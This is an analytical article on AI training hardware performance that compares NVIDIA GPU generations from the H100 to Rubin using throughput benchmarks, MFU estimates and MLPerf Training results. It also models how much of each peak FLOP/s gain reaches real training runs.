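Spreading the experts over several servers can reduce throughput. In February 2026, NVIDIA trained GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight MoE model, in BF16 on 64 B300s and got 228 TFLOP/s per GPU with the experts spread over all 64. With a minor update of the same software and the experts spread over groups of eight GPUs, it got 412. GB300 throughput, with groups of 64 GPUs, was about 526 in both versions.

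Uneven tuning may exaggerate the racks' advantage. Between that update and April, throughput for Qwen3-235B on the B300 rose from 391 to 720 TFLOP/s after NVIDIA changed the micro-batch size and pipeline schedule. Throughput on the GB300 rose only 6% over the same period.

### The 1,648 TFLOP/s record

In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. It described this as an increase of about threefold in a single generation over the 606 TFLOP/s in "earlier GB200 NVL72 results", although the ratio is 2.7.

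The announcement doesn't state the number format, but the run almost certainly used MXFP8. The August 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists 1,635 TFLOP/s in MXFP8 for the same model on the same number of GB300s and no NVFP4 result for DeepSeek-V3. If the run did use MXFP8, the record is an MFU of 33% against the FP8 peak, or 11% against the GB300's NVFP4 peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s.

NVIDIA's FLOP count per token is close to DeepSeek's. Dividing 1,635 TFLOP/s by the listed 6,288 tokens per second gives 260 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's count with attention to earlier tokens is 250 billion, and the module that predicts an additional token adds about 4%. By DeepSeek's count, the original run on H800s had an MFU of 19% against the FP8 peak. At the August speed, GB300s would process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens in about 654,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.66 million on the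 H800s. A real run would take longer, because NVIDIA's benchmark makes the router send every expert the same number of tokens.

The Megatron Core paper reports DeepSeek-V3 training throughput on Hopper and Blackwell with software from the same period. In March 2026, throughput per GPU was 368 TFLOP/s on 1,024 H100s (19% MFU), 1,048 on 256 GB200s (21%) and 1,233 on 256 GB300s (25%), all in 8-bit formats. From the H100 to the GB200, throughput rose 2.8-fold, while the FP8 peak rose 2.5-fold and HBM bandwidth 2.4-fold. The larger NVLink domain and memory more than made up for the slight drop in bandwidth per FLOP.

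Traffic to and from HBM has nevertheless become a larger part of the step. The byte count for DeepSeek-V3's normalization, SwiGLU, routing and conversions was about 140 MB per token. Moving that much data at 8 TB/s takes 17.5 microseconds, or 11% of the 159 microseconds of GPU time per token in the August result. The share was only 6% on the H800, and it grew because training became four times as fast while bandwidth rose only 2.4-fold. Newer fused kernels have probably removed some of this traffic. Even without fusion and at half the rated bandwidth, the traffic would take 22% of the GPU time, which is only a third of the time not accounted for by arithmetic at peak speed.

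### How much of the gain came from hardware

NVIDIA releases its training software in containers named after the year and month. The next table compares DeepSeek-V3 training on 256 GPUs in MXFP8 across four of these containers.

| Container | GB200, TFLOP/s | GB300, TFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.11 | 1,003 | 1,088 | 1.08 |
| 26.02 | 1,028 | 1,199 | 1.17 |
| 26.04 | 1,090 | 1,290 | 1.18 |
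| 26.08 | 1,276 | 1,635 | 1.28 |

With the August software, the GB300 is 1.28 times as fast as the GB200, so software and other differences in set-up account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 in NVIDIA's 2.7-fold comparison. The baseline of 606 TFLOP/s is lower than every GB200 result for DeepSeek-V3 in these tables. In September 2025, the GB200 already reached 738 or 899 TFLOP/s, depending on how finely the software scaled the FP8 values, although those runs discarded tokens when an expert received too many. In November, it reached 782 TFLOP/s even in BF16.

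NVIDIA also says that software alone made the same GB300 racks 1.5 times as fast in six months. The table shows a gain of this size, from 1,088 to 1,635 TFLOP/s, but over nine months. MFU rose from 22% to 33% on the same hardware. The GB200 gained 27% over the same period, so the GB300's advantage over the GB200 depends on the software version.

Much of the work went into keeping the GPUs supplied with instructions. Each kernel launch takes the CPU several microseconds, which is too slow for the many small kernels of low-precision MoE training. A CUDA graph avoids most of these launches by recording a sequence of kernels that the GPU can replay after a single launch. However, the recorded sizes must stay fixed, and the number of tokens each expert receives changes at every step.

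The March software recorded only attention, routing and other parts of fixed size in CUDA graphs. On the GB200, this made DeepSeek-V3 training about 10% faster and took about 7 GB of extra memory. NVIDIA later wrote kernels that read the token counts directly from GPU memory, so the CPU no longer waits for them. These and other fused kernels, together with CUDA graphs, made DeepSeek-V3 training more than 8% faster. NVIDIA also moved attention from 16-bit formats to MXFP8.

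The GB300's larger memory helps it use such software. In June 2026, an NVIDIA engineer added settings for recording the whole training step on the GB200. According to *feat(recipe): DSV3 GB200 MXFP8 full-iter CG recipe* (dingqingy-nv, 2026), the GB200 must recompute the attention up-projections to fit the run in memory, while the GB300 can run without any recomputation. The recomputation adds only 2.6% more arithmetic, so it explains only a small part of the GB300's 28% lead.

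Other training programs started with lower throughput. NVIDIA reports that its changes to TorchTitan, PyTorch's training code, made DeepSeek-V3 training about six times as fast on the GB300. In JAX, Google's machine-learning software, throughput on 256 GPUs rose nearly tenfold in six months to 1,025 TFLOP/s per GPU, so it started at little more than 100, or about 2% of the FP8 peak. On the B200, PyTorch reports that MXFP8 and DeepSeek's exchange software together made TorchTitan up to 41% faster. All these gains are larger than the GB300's hardware advantage over the GB200.

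The choice of 256 GPUs matters less. When NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 GB300s, Megatron Core kept 98.5% of its throughput per GPU, and TorchTitan and JAX each kept 97%. The expert exchanges stay within a rack at either size, and gradient traffic between racks can overlap with computation.

### The GB300's advantage on other models

The August tables include other MoE models, all in MXFP8. The last column gives the difference in layout or micro-batch size on the GB300.

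| Model | GPUs | GB200, TFLOP/s | GB300, TFLOP/s | Ratio | Change on the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 128 | 706 | 748 | 1.06 | None |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | 923 | 1,029 | 1.11 | Larger micro-batch |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 934 | 1,077 | 1.15 | Smaller expert groups |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 | 1,077 | 1,306 | 1.21 | Half the pipeline stages, larger micro-batch |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 1,276 | 1,635 | 1.28 | Half the pipeline stages, smaller expert groups |
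| Nemotron 3 Super | 64 | 600 | 831 | 1.39 | No splitting of matrices |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 256 | 923 | 1,281 | 1.39 | No splitting of matrices |

The GB300 leads the GB200 by only 6% when both use the same layout, but by 39% when its extra memory lets it avoid splitting matrices between pairs of GPUs. This suggests that most of its advantage on large MoE models comes from memory capacity.

Dense models complicate this explanation. In April, the GB300 was 27% faster than the GB200 on Llama 3 70B in FP8, up from 5% in November. The April runs used 64 GPUs of each type, with the same listed layout and micro-batch size. Extra memory may still have helped through unlisted settings such as recomputation. A higher sustained clock speed is another possible reason, since dense models keep the matrix units busier and are more likely to reach the power limit. HBM bandwidth cannot be the cause because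 it is the same on both chips.

Dense models also benefit more from lower-precision formats. In April, switching from MXFP8 to NVFP4 made Llama 3.1 405B 1.43 times as fast on 256 GB200s and 1.47 times as fast on 256 GB300s, where it reached 3,594 TFLOP/s. In August, the same switch made Nemotron 3 Super only 2% faster on the GB200 and 4% faster on the GB300. Its 864 TFLOP/s on the GB300 was 17% of the FP8 peak but only 6% of the NVFP4 peak. NVFP4's higher peak does little to speed up a model whose GEMMs take up only a small part of the step.

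DeepSeek-V3 lies between these cases. The Megatron Core paper reports 857 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 on 256 GB200s, so MXFP8 made training 1.22 times as fast. Because MXFP8 also doubles the peak, MFU fell from 34% to 21%.

### Cost and reliability

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimated that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server with its share of networking and storage, and about $3.9 million for a 72-GPU GB200 rack. This comes to about $31,000 per H100 and $54,000 per GB200. With operating costs included, they put the GB200 at about 1.6 times the cost of an H100, so it needs about 1.6 times the throughput to match the H100's throughput per dollar.

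Reliability was a serious problem when Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025. The copper backplane that carries NVLink traffic within the rack failed even after extensive testing, and operators complained that the tools for diagnosing the faults were poor. According to Patel and Nishball, nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and even the leading AI developers still relied on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs.

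The faster a GB200 trains, the more downtime it can have before it loses its cost advantage over the H100. At 606 TFLOP/s, NVIDIA's early figure, it would have been 1.8 times as fast as the H100, which reached 338 TFLOP/s in September 2025. Losing an extra 11% of the time to failures would then have cancelled the cost advantage, compared with an extra 44% using the March 2026 results. Large runs were also possible by March 2026, as NVIDIA's 711-hour record from 6,144 GB200s shows.

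Patel and Nishball also found that the H100 took time to reach good utilization. On 128 H100s, the BF16 MFU of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, which made training 57% faster. In FP8, MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. They attribute the gains to faster kernels and to communication software that occupies fewer multiprocessors. By December, the H100 had been in mass deployment for about two years.

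Later gains on the H100 were smaller. Llama 3 8B training sped up only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3 training sped up 9%, from 338 to 368 TFLOP/s, between September 2025 and March 2026. Blackwell's software was still improving much faster in August 2026, so its MFU in any one month is a poor guide to what the hardware can eventually achieve.

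## MLPerf training results from Hopper to Rubin

MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long submitters take to train a given model on a given dataset to a set quality. If a lower-precision number format makes each step faster but the model then needs more steps, the score reflects both effects. NVIDIA's own performance pages report training speed at settings NVIDIA chooses, but not how well the model learns.

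### How MLPerf Training works

MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists the target for Llama 3.1 405B as a log perplexity of 5.6 on the C4 text dataset. Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Submitters run each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Results outside the image tests still vary by very roughly 5%. Everyone in the Closed division must train the same model so that systems can be compared. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the suite as peer-reviewed, and MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates results after publication.

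The rules also restrict the training settings. On GPT-OSS 20B, a small MoE model from OpenAI, submitters may change only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises (MLCommons, 2026). These settings can affect training time more than the chip does. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack in the Open division, which has looser rules. With no increase in GPU speed, shortening the warm-up cut the time from 475 to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch cut it to 50. Comparing chips at the same GPU count reduces this problem, because submitters usually choose larger batches for larger clusters.

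The DeepSeek-V3 test starts from a partly trained checkpoint and ends when validation loss reaches 3.6, according to MLCommons (2026). Submitters may not cap the number of tokens an expert receives. This makes the test more realistic than NVIDIA's throughput benchmark, in which the router sends every expert the same number of tokens.

However, the test is very short, taking 8 minutes on 1,024 GB300s, or 137 GPU-hours. At the speed of NVIDIA's August benchmark, the full pretraining run would take about 654,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3.1's training had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, so a typical MLPerf run ends before a failure is likely. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* notes that production runs can last weeks or months and their throughput also depends on resilience. MLPerf results also reveal little about how untuned code performs, since chip makers and cloud companies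 optimize their software for these particular models.

### Hopper to Blackwell

In round 5.0 (June 2025), NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B in 269.12 minutes on 512 H100s and in 121.09 minutes on 512 GB200s, so the newer chip was 2.2 times as fast. Both entries used FP8. The GB200's peak FP8 throughput is 2.5 times the H100's, and its HBM bandwidth is 2.4 times as high.

A run that spent all its time on FP8 arithmetic or HBM traffic should therefore have sped up at least 2.4-fold. The measured gain was slightly smaller, but a 5% error in each result could explain most of the difference. Some parts of the chip also improved less. NVLink bandwidth only doubled, and the GB200 computes just 1.3 times as many exponentials per second as the H100, which limits the speedup of softmax.

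NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GB200 on this test, an MFU of 39% against the FP8 peak. If that figure comes from the 512-GPU run, the H100s reached about 880 TFLOP/s, or 45%. From the H100 to the GB200, MFU fell by about five points while training time fell by more than half. Everyday use can be much slower than a tuned benchmark, as NVIDIA's 608 research jobs averaged only 248 TFLOP/s on H100s.

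The GB200 gained at least as much on three smaller tests, each on eight GPUs:

| Test | H100, minutes | GB200, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2 (image generation) | 33.97 | 12.86 | 2.64 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA (fine-tuning) | 27.93 | 11.14 | 2.51 |
| R-GAT (graph neural network) | 11.18 | 4.97 | 2.25 |

The H100 times come from the previous round, so newer software contributed to these gains. LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, also benefited from memory capacity. One GB200 GPU could hold all of Llama 2 70B, so the GPUs didn't have to exchange pieces of each layer's work.

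The H200 is a better test of memory because its arithmetic units are the same as the H100's. After round 5.0, NVIDIA reported an unofficial H200 time of 21.84 minutes on the LoRA test, 10% faster than its official result, which must have been about 24 minutes. That official result and the H100's time of 27.93 minutes are both from round 4.1. The H200 was therefore about 16% faster, with 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity. Better memory sped up fine-tuning, but by much less than the increase in bandwidth, and the extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

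### GB200 to GB300

NVIDIA made the first FP4 submissions in round 5.1, in November 2025. It used NVFP4 for every language model but switched to FP8 for the last few training steps to improve accuracy. Throughput per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B, with about 2,500 GB200s, was 42% higher than in the previous round's FP8 entry. NVFP4 doubles the GB200's peak throughput relative to FP8, and part of the 42% gain came from other software improvements.

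NVIDIA has also compared four entries for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs. The MFUs in the next table are estimates that start from 1,960 TFLOP/s for the GB200 in FP8 and assume that every entry needed the same number of tokens.

| GPU and format | Round | Speed, relative to H100 | Peak FLOP/s in that format | HBM bandwidth | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 45% |
| GB200, FP8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 39% |
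| GB200, NVFP4 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 28% |
| GB300, NVFP4 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 25% |

The last row implies about 3,700 TFLOP/s per GB300, close to the 3,594 that NVIDIA reported for the same model on 256 GB300s in April 2026.

Most of the fall in MFU comes with the change of format. This fits a memory wall, since NVFP4 halves the GB200's bandwidth per FLOP, but it also fits the simpler explanation that attention and other work outside NVFP4 did not get faster. These entries don't separate the two explanations. They are also weak evidence about long-run accuracy, because at these speeds the test covers only about 3 billion tokens, far too few to reveal the late divergence that Agrusa and colleagues saw.

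In round 5.1, the GB300 was 1.3 times as fast as the GB200 in the same format. Its NVFP4 peak is 1.5 times as high, and its HBM bandwidth is the same. Faster GEMMs probably explain only about half of the speedup. If the GB200's GEMMs ran at 70% of peak, an MFU of 28% means they took about 40% of the time. Making them 1.5 times as fast would speed up the run by 16%. The GB300's faster exponential unit also made the attention block up to 1.3 times as fast in MLPerf tests.

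By round 6.0, in June 2026, the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale, a larger gain than the increase in peak NVFP4 throughput. NVIDIA credits the GB300's larger memory and higher power limit. A comparison of two Hopper systems supports the explanation about power. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, found that the LoRA test took 30% to 35% longer on GH200s than on the same number of H200s. KRAI attributes the difference largely to power, as the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700.

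The cloud company Lambda finished the LoRA test in 1.26 minutes on 72 GB300s, using FP8 rather than NVFP4, according to its *MLPerf Training v5.1*. That is 27% faster than the previous round's best time on 72 GB200s, 1.598 minutes, although both chips have the same FP8 peak. Lambda attributes a factor of 1.12 to the new hardware and 1.13 to newer software. NVIDIA says the GB300 can hold the whole model during this test without moving data to CPU memory, which may account for much of the hardware gain.

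In a separate trial with Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s, Lambda found NVFP4 13% faster than FP8 on average, although its table shows FP8 as the faster of the two. NVFP4 doubles peak throughput, but a 13% gain is plausible for such a small model. NVIDIA used FP8 instead of BF16 for the attention inputs of Llama 3.1 8B, which made attention up to 1.3 times as fast and the whole run 5% faster. This implies that attention, which NVFP4 GEMMs do not speed up, took at least a fifth of the run time. In round 6.0, several of NVIDIA's partners, including Cisco and Dell, still used FP8.

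Small models also lose more time between kernels. In round 6.0, CUDA graphs and fused kernels made GPT-OSS 20B train 93% faster, while DeepSeek-V3 gained a little over 8%. These optimizations sped up GPT-OSS more than the move from the GB200 to the GB300 did.

### GB300 to Rubin

Rubin first appeared in round 6.1, on November 16, 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 on the GB300. That is a speed-up of 1.94 times, which NVIDIA rounds to 2. The speed-ups on the other six tests were 1.4 to 1.6 times. The table ranks all seven speed-ups together with the changes in specifications.

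| Specification or test | GPUs | Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: FP8 peak | – | 3.5 |
| Specification: HBM bandwidth | – | 2.4 |
| Specification: NVFP4 peak | – | 2.3 |
| Test: DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 1.94 |
| Specification: NVLink bandwidth | – | 1.7 |
| Specification: BF16 peak | – | 1.6 |
| Test: GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Test: Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Test: Llama 2 70B LoRA | 72 | 1.5 |
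| Test: FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
| Test: Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
| Test: DLRMv4 (recommendation) | 128 | 1.4 |
| Specification: HBM capacity | – | 1.0 |

The NVLink ratio is based on the 3.0 TB/s listed on NVIDIA's current product page. The summary of NVIDIA's MLPerf post still lists 3.6 TB/s, which would make the ratio 2.0. That is almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's speed-up and could wrongly suggest that NVLink bandwidth determined the speed-up.

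HBM bandwidth rose slightly more than the NVFP4 peak, so bandwidth per NVFP4 FLOP did not fall. A run would have been 2.4 times as fast on Rubin if it had spent all its time waiting for HBM, and 2.3 times as fast if it had spent all its time on NVFP4 GEMMs. Every test sped up by less than 2.3 times, so work that sped up by a smaller factor must have taken a substantial part of the time.

The argument also holds for FP8, although bandwidth per FP8 FLOP fell by about a third, which makes FP8 kernels more likely to be memory-bound on Rubin than on the GB300. A fully memory-bound kernel should still run 2.4 times as fast on Rubin if it uses the same share of the rated bandwidth on both chips. A shortage of HBM bandwidth can therefore explain why a test sped up by less than 3.5 times, but it can't explain a speedup of less than 2.4 times.

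The estimated share of the GB300's time spent on other work depends on how much that work sped up on Rubin. If Rubin ran NVFP4 GEMMs and memory-bound operations 2.3 times as fast as the GB300 and everything else at the same speed, the other work would have taken 15% of the GB300's time on DeepSeek-V3, 34% on a test that ran 1.6 times as fast on Rubin, and 50% on one that ran 1.4 times as fast. It is more realistic to assume that much of the other work also sped up, but by less than 2.3 times, in which case its share was larger.

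### Why most tests gained only 1.4 to 1.6 times

Number formats are one likely reason. BF16 GEMMs, and probably 32-bit exponentials, can run only 1.6 times as fast on Rubin, so a test that spends much of its time on either will speed up by far less than the NVFP4 ratio. The small language models may well be such tests, since attention already took at least a fifth of the time in NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 8B run on Blackwell.

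Rubin's apparent efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 depends on which format's peak throughput is used to calculate MFU. In round 6.0, NVIDIA used MXFP8 for the model's attention and output layer. If the GB300s in round 6.1 trained as fast as in the August throughput benchmark, they reached about 1,600 TFLOP/s each and Rubin about 3,100. MFU would then be 18% for Rubin and 32% for the GB300 against their FP8 peaks, or 9% for Rubin and 11% for the GB300 against their NVFP4 peaks. The true values are probably somewhat lower on both chips, since the MLPerf test has uneven routing.

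Some of the tests give each GPU very little work. One of NVIDIA's configurations for 72 GB200s trains on nine sequences per step and splits each among eight GPUs. If the sequences have 8,192 tokens, each GPU gets 1,024. Based on the estimates for NVFP4, the forward and backward passes for that many tokens would take about 0.2 milliseconds on Rubin for a layer the size of Llama 3 70B's, excluding attention. Dozens of kernels run in that time, so the delays between them add up, and faster arithmetic and memory don't shorten those delays.

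The reinforcement learning test fits the memory explanation especially poorly. It includes generating text, which is usually memory-bound, so Rubin's speedup on that part should have been close to 2.4x, but the speedup on the whole test was only 1.4x. The GPUs may have spent much of the time on other things, such as waiting for the longest answers to finish or copying new weights to the software that generates text. Recommendation models also tend to read a lot of memory for little arithmetic, yet the speedup on that test was also only 1.4x.

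Communication between racks probably slowed DeepSeek-V3 training only slightly. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of about 97%. Within the rack, tokens still travel between experts over NVLink, whose bandwidth grew only 1.7-fold. But by round 6.0, NVIDIA's software could overlap nearly all of this traffic with arithmetic, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 training sped up by a factor of more than 1.7.

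Larger clusters are less efficient. In round 6.0, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. The first doubling was 90% efficient and the second only 76%, though CoreWeave calls the scaling "near-linear". The fastest DeepSeek-V3 time of round 6.1, which NVIDIA set with 10,240 GB300s, is therefore of little use for comparing the GB300 with Rubin.

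Rubin also has no more memory than the GB300, whereas the GB300 had the advantage of more memory than the GB200. A model that had to be split among several GPUs on the GB300 therefore usually needs the same split on Rubin.

Finally, Rubin's software is new. NVIDIA has since repeated three of the tests (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and DLRMv4) with newer software and got shorter times, though MLCommons has not verified these results. The GB300 also improved after its debut. Lambda's time for Llama 3.1 8B on 72 of them fell from 14.25 minutes in round 5.1 to 11.59 minutes in round 6.0, a 23% speedup.

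Some software improvements also speed up older chips, so they do not necessarily widen a new chip's lead. When NVIDIA reran the LoRA test after round 5.0, the H200 gained 10% and the GB200 gained 8%. The GB300 was also still improving when Rubin arrived. In June, 2,048 GB300s needed 11,300 GPU-minutes for DeepSeek-V3, and in November, 1,024 needed 8,200. The smaller cluster size probably explains some of that difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

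## How much of the gain in peak FLOP/s reaches training runs

The table gives the closest available comparison for each step from the A100 to Rubin. An asterisk marks throughput estimated from MLPerf training times. The growth columns show the factor by which throughput, dense peak FLOP/s and HBM bandwidth rose, and the last column lists what changed besides the chip.

| Step | Model | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU | Throughput | Peak | Bandwidth | Also changed |
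|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | Dense, 175B | BF16 | 204 to 534 | 65% to 54% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | Software, model details |
| H100 to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | FP8 | 880* to 1,960 | 45% to 39% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | – |
| H100 to GB200 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 368 to 1,048 | 19% to 21% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | GPU count |
| GB200 to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | NVFP4 | 2,800* to 3,700* | 28% to 25% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | – |
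| GB200 to GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | MXFP8 | 1,276 to 1,635 | 26% to 33% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Layout |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 1,600* to 3,100* | 32% to 18% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | Software age |
| H100 to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | FP8 to NVFP4 | 880* to 3,700* | 45% to 25% | 4.2 | 7.6 | 2.4 | Format, software |
| H100 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 368 to 3,100* | 19% to 18% | 8.4 | 8.8 | 5.7 | Software age, test |

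The A100 figure comes from MegaScale's 256-GPU test, and the H100's BF16 figure comes from Patel and Nishball's runs on 128 GPUs. The Llama rows use MLPerf rounds 5.0 and 5.1. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures 368 and 1,048 come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, and the GB200-to-GB300 row comes from NVIDIA's August benchmarks. The estimate for Rubin is based on the MLPerf times that NVIDIA published in November 2026 and on the assumption that both chips ran mostly in MXFP8.

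When the number format stayed the same and the software was of similar age, throughput rose almost as much as peak FLOP/s or more than it. MFU fell sharply in two cases: when Llama training changed from FP8 to NVFP4, and when DeepSeek-V3 training moved to Rubin, the newest chip.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where DeepSeek-V3's MFU hardly changed from the H100 to Rubin even though bandwidth per FP8 FLOP fell by 35%. Its MFU on the H100 was only 19%, partly because exchanges between experts on different servers were slow. It therefore had more to gain from a better interconnect than dense models, which started at 45%.

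### A model of the speedup

Suppose the old chip spends a share f of each training step on memory-bound work and a share c on work that the new chip does not speed up, such as waiting for kernel launches. The rest is compute-bound. If peak FLOP/s rises by a factor p and HBM bandwidth by a factor b, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f − c)/p + f/b + c).

From the H100 to Rubin, b is 5.7, and p depends on the formats. The next table sets f at 0.2.

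| Formats, H100 to Rubin | Rise in peak | Speedup, c = 0 | Speedup, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 to BF16 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| FP8 to FP8 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| FP8 to NVFP4 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| BF16 to NVFP4 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

A run that stays in FP8 gets most of the gain in peak FLOP/s, while a run that goes from BF16 to NVFP4 gets half of it. If 5% of the old step time does not speed up, the 35-fold rise in peak FLOP/s makes the step only about 9 times faster. The part that did not speed up then takes 47% of the new step time, memory-bound work takes 33%, and compute-bound work takes 20%.

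Janapa Reddi defines the binding constraint as the one that would raise throughput most if relaxed. In this example, Rubin would be 31% faster with half the fixed work, 20% faster with twice the bandwidth, and 11% faster with twice the peak FLOP/s.

The model assumes that the three kinds of work never overlap, that every operation stays in its category, and that both chips reach the same share of their rated performance. It also assumes that all compute-bound work moves to the new format and that memory traffic stays the same. These last two assumptions are doubtful for NVFP4. Training recipes keep some layers in BF16, and memory traffic can change because format conversion adds to it while inputs with fewer bits reduce it.

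An f of 0.2 is only an illustration. Based on the byte counts for one Llama-sized layer, memory-bound operations took 5% of the H100's time in BF16 and 14% in FP8. With f at 0.05 and c at 0, the model gives a 28-fold speedup from BF16 to NVFP4. The full estimate for the layer was lower, at 25-fold, because it includes the time for format conversion.

### Testing the model against measured speedups

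The next table compares the measurements with predictions for f = 0.2 and c = 0. The last column gives the value of c that would make the prediction match the measurement.

| Step | Predicted | Measured | c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, BF16 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1% |
| H100 to GB200, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8% |
| H100 to GB200, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | No value fits |
| GB200 to GB300, Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4 | 1.3 | About 10% |
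| GB200 to GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | No value fits |
| GB300 to Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 29% |
| H100 to GB300, Llama 3.1 405B | 5.3 | 4.2 | 6% |
| H100 to Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 | 8.0 | 8.4 | No value fits |

The model does reasonably well on dense models, with a c between 1% and 10%. It fails on DeepSeek-V3, where it underpredicts the first two steps because it leaves out memory capacity and the larger NVLink domain, and overpredicts the step to Rubin. These errors nearly cancel from the H100 to Rubin, so the close match between 8.0 and 8.4 is a coincidence.

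A good fit also does not show that f is right, because one measured speedup cannot determine both the share of time that was memory-bound and the share that did not speed up at all. The A100-to-H100 speedup fits equally well if 23% of the A100's time was memory-bound and the rest sped up in proportion to peak FLOP/s, or if none was memory-bound and 10% did not speed up.

The step from the GB300 to Rubin is more informative because the measured speedup, 1.9-fold, is smaller than the gains in both peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. If the work that limited the speedup ran 1.6 times as fast on Rubin, the same gain as for BF16 arithmetic, it must have taken at least about half of the GB300's time.

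Estimates using Janapa Reddi's single efficiency factor come within 7% of published measurements, but they require knowing the factor for each system. Using the GB300's factor for Rubin would predict a 3.5-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3, nearly twice the measured speedup.

### Memory, interconnect or software

The memory explanation is the oldest. Gholami and colleagues retell a 1995 argument by William Wulf and Sally McKee, who coined the term "memory wall". If a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, then once a fetch takes more than five cycles, DRAM determines the program's speed and a faster processor no longer helps.

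Two measurements support this explanation for recent chips. Llama 3.1 405B's MFU fell when the GB200 switched from FP8 to NVFP4, although work not done in NVFP4 could also have caused the drop. The H200 also had a 16% lead over the H100 in LoRA fine-tuning. If bandwidth alone caused that lead, memory-bound work took nearly half of the H100's time. That share is an upper limit because the H200's larger memory capacity may also have helped, and it may not apply to pretraining because the test was fine-tuning on eight GPUs.

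NVIDIA writes that deep MoE models are "highly memory-bound during large-scale training" and gives this as a reason the GB300 beats the GB200. The two have the same memory bandwidth, so the claim can only be about memory capacity, which Rubin does not increase. A shortage of bandwidth explains less, since HBM traffic would take only about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's training step on the GB300 even at half the rated bandwidth.

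The best evidence that the interconnect affects training speed comes from nearly identical chips in different systems. DeepSeek-V3 trained 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on 72-GPU racks as on eight-GPU servers. The Megatron Core paper reports that unoptimized communication between experts can take up to 60% of training time when the experts span several servers. Within the racks, though, NVIDIA now overlaps nearly all of this communication with arithmetic, so waiting for NVLink is unlikely to explain most of Rubin's shortfall.

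Latency may matter more on Rubin than on earlier chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on the A100, however small the matrices. At its NVFP4 peak, Rubin could multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 3.9 microseconds. If Rubin has a similar floor, multiplications of this size would be too short to run at full speed. CUDA graphs remove only the part of this latency that comes from launching kernels.

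The third explanation is that software takes time to catch up. On the GB300, DeepSeek-V3 went from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months without any change to the hardware. NVIDIA lists these gains from its work on the June MLPerf round:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| CUDA graphs and fused kernels | Over 8% |
| Better overlap of expert exchanges with arithmetic | 8% |
| Faster routing and exchange kernels | 5% |
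| More even pipeline stages | 4% |

The factors multiply to 1.27, the same as the overall gain. The match is partly luck, because NVIDIA also moved attention to 8 bits and did not report the effect of that change. Still, only the fused kernels save much HBM traffic, and most of the improvement came from keeping the GPUs supplied with work.

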